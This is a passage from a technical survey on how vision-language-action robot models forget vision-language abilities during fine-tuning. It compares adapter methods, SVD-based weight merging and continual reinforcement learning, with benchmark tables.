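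Driess and colleagues measured how well robots followed instructions, which is only indirect evidence about the VLM's old abilities. How well the method works may also depend on the setup. When Dalal and colleagues rebuilt it on a backbone of only 0.5 billion parameters, it reached 48.5% on LIBERO-PRO, compared with 61.0% for ordinary training. Physical Intelligence nevertheless adopted the method for π0.6, according to *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026).

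### Specialized adapters

VLA-GSE freezes most of the backbone and trains small adapters inside it. Like MedQwen, it starts each adapter from a different slice of the original matrix and uses a router to pick two for each input. The router chooses among seven specialized adapters, while an eighth, which starts from the strongest slice, is always active. VLA-GSE also subtracts the adapters' average starting contribution from the frozen matrix so that the model initially behaves close to the original.

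Jiang and colleagues compared it with other ways of turning Qwen3-VL-4B into a VLA. The vision-language averages below are calculated from their eight test scores. LIBERO-Plus measures robot success when lighting, camera position and other conditions change.

| Weights updated | Vision-language average | LIBERO-Plus success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.4 | |
| All weights | 42.0 | 74.9 |
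| LoRA | 76.5 | 69.2 |
| VLA-GSE | 76.5 | 81.2 |

Ordinary LoRA prevented nearly all of the forgetting, but the model controlled robots somewhat less well than after full tuning. The specialized adapters more than closed that gap without further forgetting. Jiang and colleagues compared only adapter designs and full tuning, so their results don't show whether attention or MLP updates caused the forgetting.

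LoRA doesn't always offer this protection. Dalal and colleagues also trained their small backbone with LoRA, at rank 64, and it still lost most of its visual reasoning score under ordinary behavior cloning. The backbone size, adapter rank and training setup all differ, so it is unclear which explains the contrast.

### Undoing part of the change after training

Aissi and colleagues repaired finished VLAs by combining their weights with those of PaliGemma, the 3-billion-parameter VLM they came from. For each matrix, they took the change made by robot training and split it into separate directions by singular value decomposition. They then learned how much of each direction to keep:

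$$W = W_{\text{VLM}} + \sum_k \alpha_k\,\sigma_k u_k v_k^\top, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_k \le 1$$

Here the vectors $u_k$ and $v_k$ define direction $k$, and $\sigma_k$ is its strength. Setting every $\alpha_k$ to zero restores the VLM, and setting them all to one restores the VLA. The researchers trained about 380,000 of these coefficients on 5,000 captions from PaliGemma and 5,000 action examples from the VLA, which took about three hours on one GPU.

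| Model | Visual questions (VQAv2, %) | Robot success, three-suite average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 53.8 | 0.0 |
| π0.5 | 8.2 | 91.3 |
| π0.5, one coefficient per layer | 38.2 | 4.3 |
| π0.5, one coefficient per direction | 48.7 | 90.2 |
| π0-FAST | 9.9 | 80.0 |
| π0-FAST, 30% of every change kept | 32.4 | 0.0 |
| π0-FAST, one coefficient per direction | 28.9 | 71.4 |

Shrinking every change to 30% of its size had worked well on LLaVA-OneVision, but here it destroyed the robot skill completely. Precise movements seem to depend on many small changes, and uniform shrinking weakens them all. For π0.5, the learned coefficients removed the 200 or so strongest directions and kept much of the weaker ones. Most of the damage to language therefore came from a limited set of large changes that were unnecessary for controlling the robot.

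The repair shows that one set of weights can support both captioning and robot control. It doesn't prove that π0.5 had retained its old knowledge, because the method brings back PaliGemma's original weights. Matching PaliGemma's output probabilities was especially important. When Aissi and colleagues removed the KL term that encouraged this, the caption score fell from 29.5 to 7.9, while robot success remained at about 94%.

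### When sequential robot training forgets little

Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) reached a much more optimistic conclusion in *Simple Recipe Works*. They trained VLAs on one robot task after another with GRPO and LoRA, using no other protection against forgetting. Average performance on earlier tasks fell by 0.3 and 1.0 points in two groups of LIBERO tasks and rose by 2.4 points in a third. A 30-task sequence also caused little forgetting.

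They then removed one ingredient at a time:

| Training on LIBERO-Spatial | Final success on trained tasks (%) | Forgetting (points) | Success on untrained tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with LoRA | 81.2 | 0.3 | 57.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning instead | 29.9 | 78.7 | 1.1 |
| A 12-million-parameter model instead | 13.1 | 11.4 | 0.0 |
| No LoRA | 7.3 | 40.9 | 0.0 |

All three ingredients were necessary. The result without LoRA is surprising, since most of the earlier VLM studies found that reinforcement learning limited forgetting even when it updated every weight. Hu and colleagues suggest that full tuning changed some layers far more than others. The rank of the updates probably didn't cause the collapse, because LoRA at rank 512 produced updates of similar average rank to full tuning's but lost only 0.6 points. Full tuning's updates were about ten times as large by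 one measure, so an unsuitable learning rate could also explain the collapse.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) agrees with the supervised result, finding that plain supervised training on a sequence of tasks lowered success on earlier tasks by 56 to 76 points. The models resisted forgetting when the researchers replayed old examples. Storing 20% of each task's data nearly eliminated forgetting, and storing 2% limited it to roughly 10 to 20 points.

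The same study swapped parts between versions of π0 saved before and after training on a new task. Using the newer backbone with the older action expert reduced success on the previous task more than the reverse combination did. This suggests that more of the forgetting occurred in the backbone, though parts trained at different times may also work poorly together. With the newer backbone, π0 needed only about 6% to 11% of the original training steps to regain its best score on the previous task.

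Hu and colleagues measured robot tasks and didn't test whether the models could still answer questions about pictures, so their findings don't contradict the collapse on POPE. Their models had also learned robot control before the sequence began, so the new outputs were close to the old ones. The models needed this earlier training to earn any rewards, since PaliGemma, which had no robot training, succeeded on none of the LIBERO tasks.
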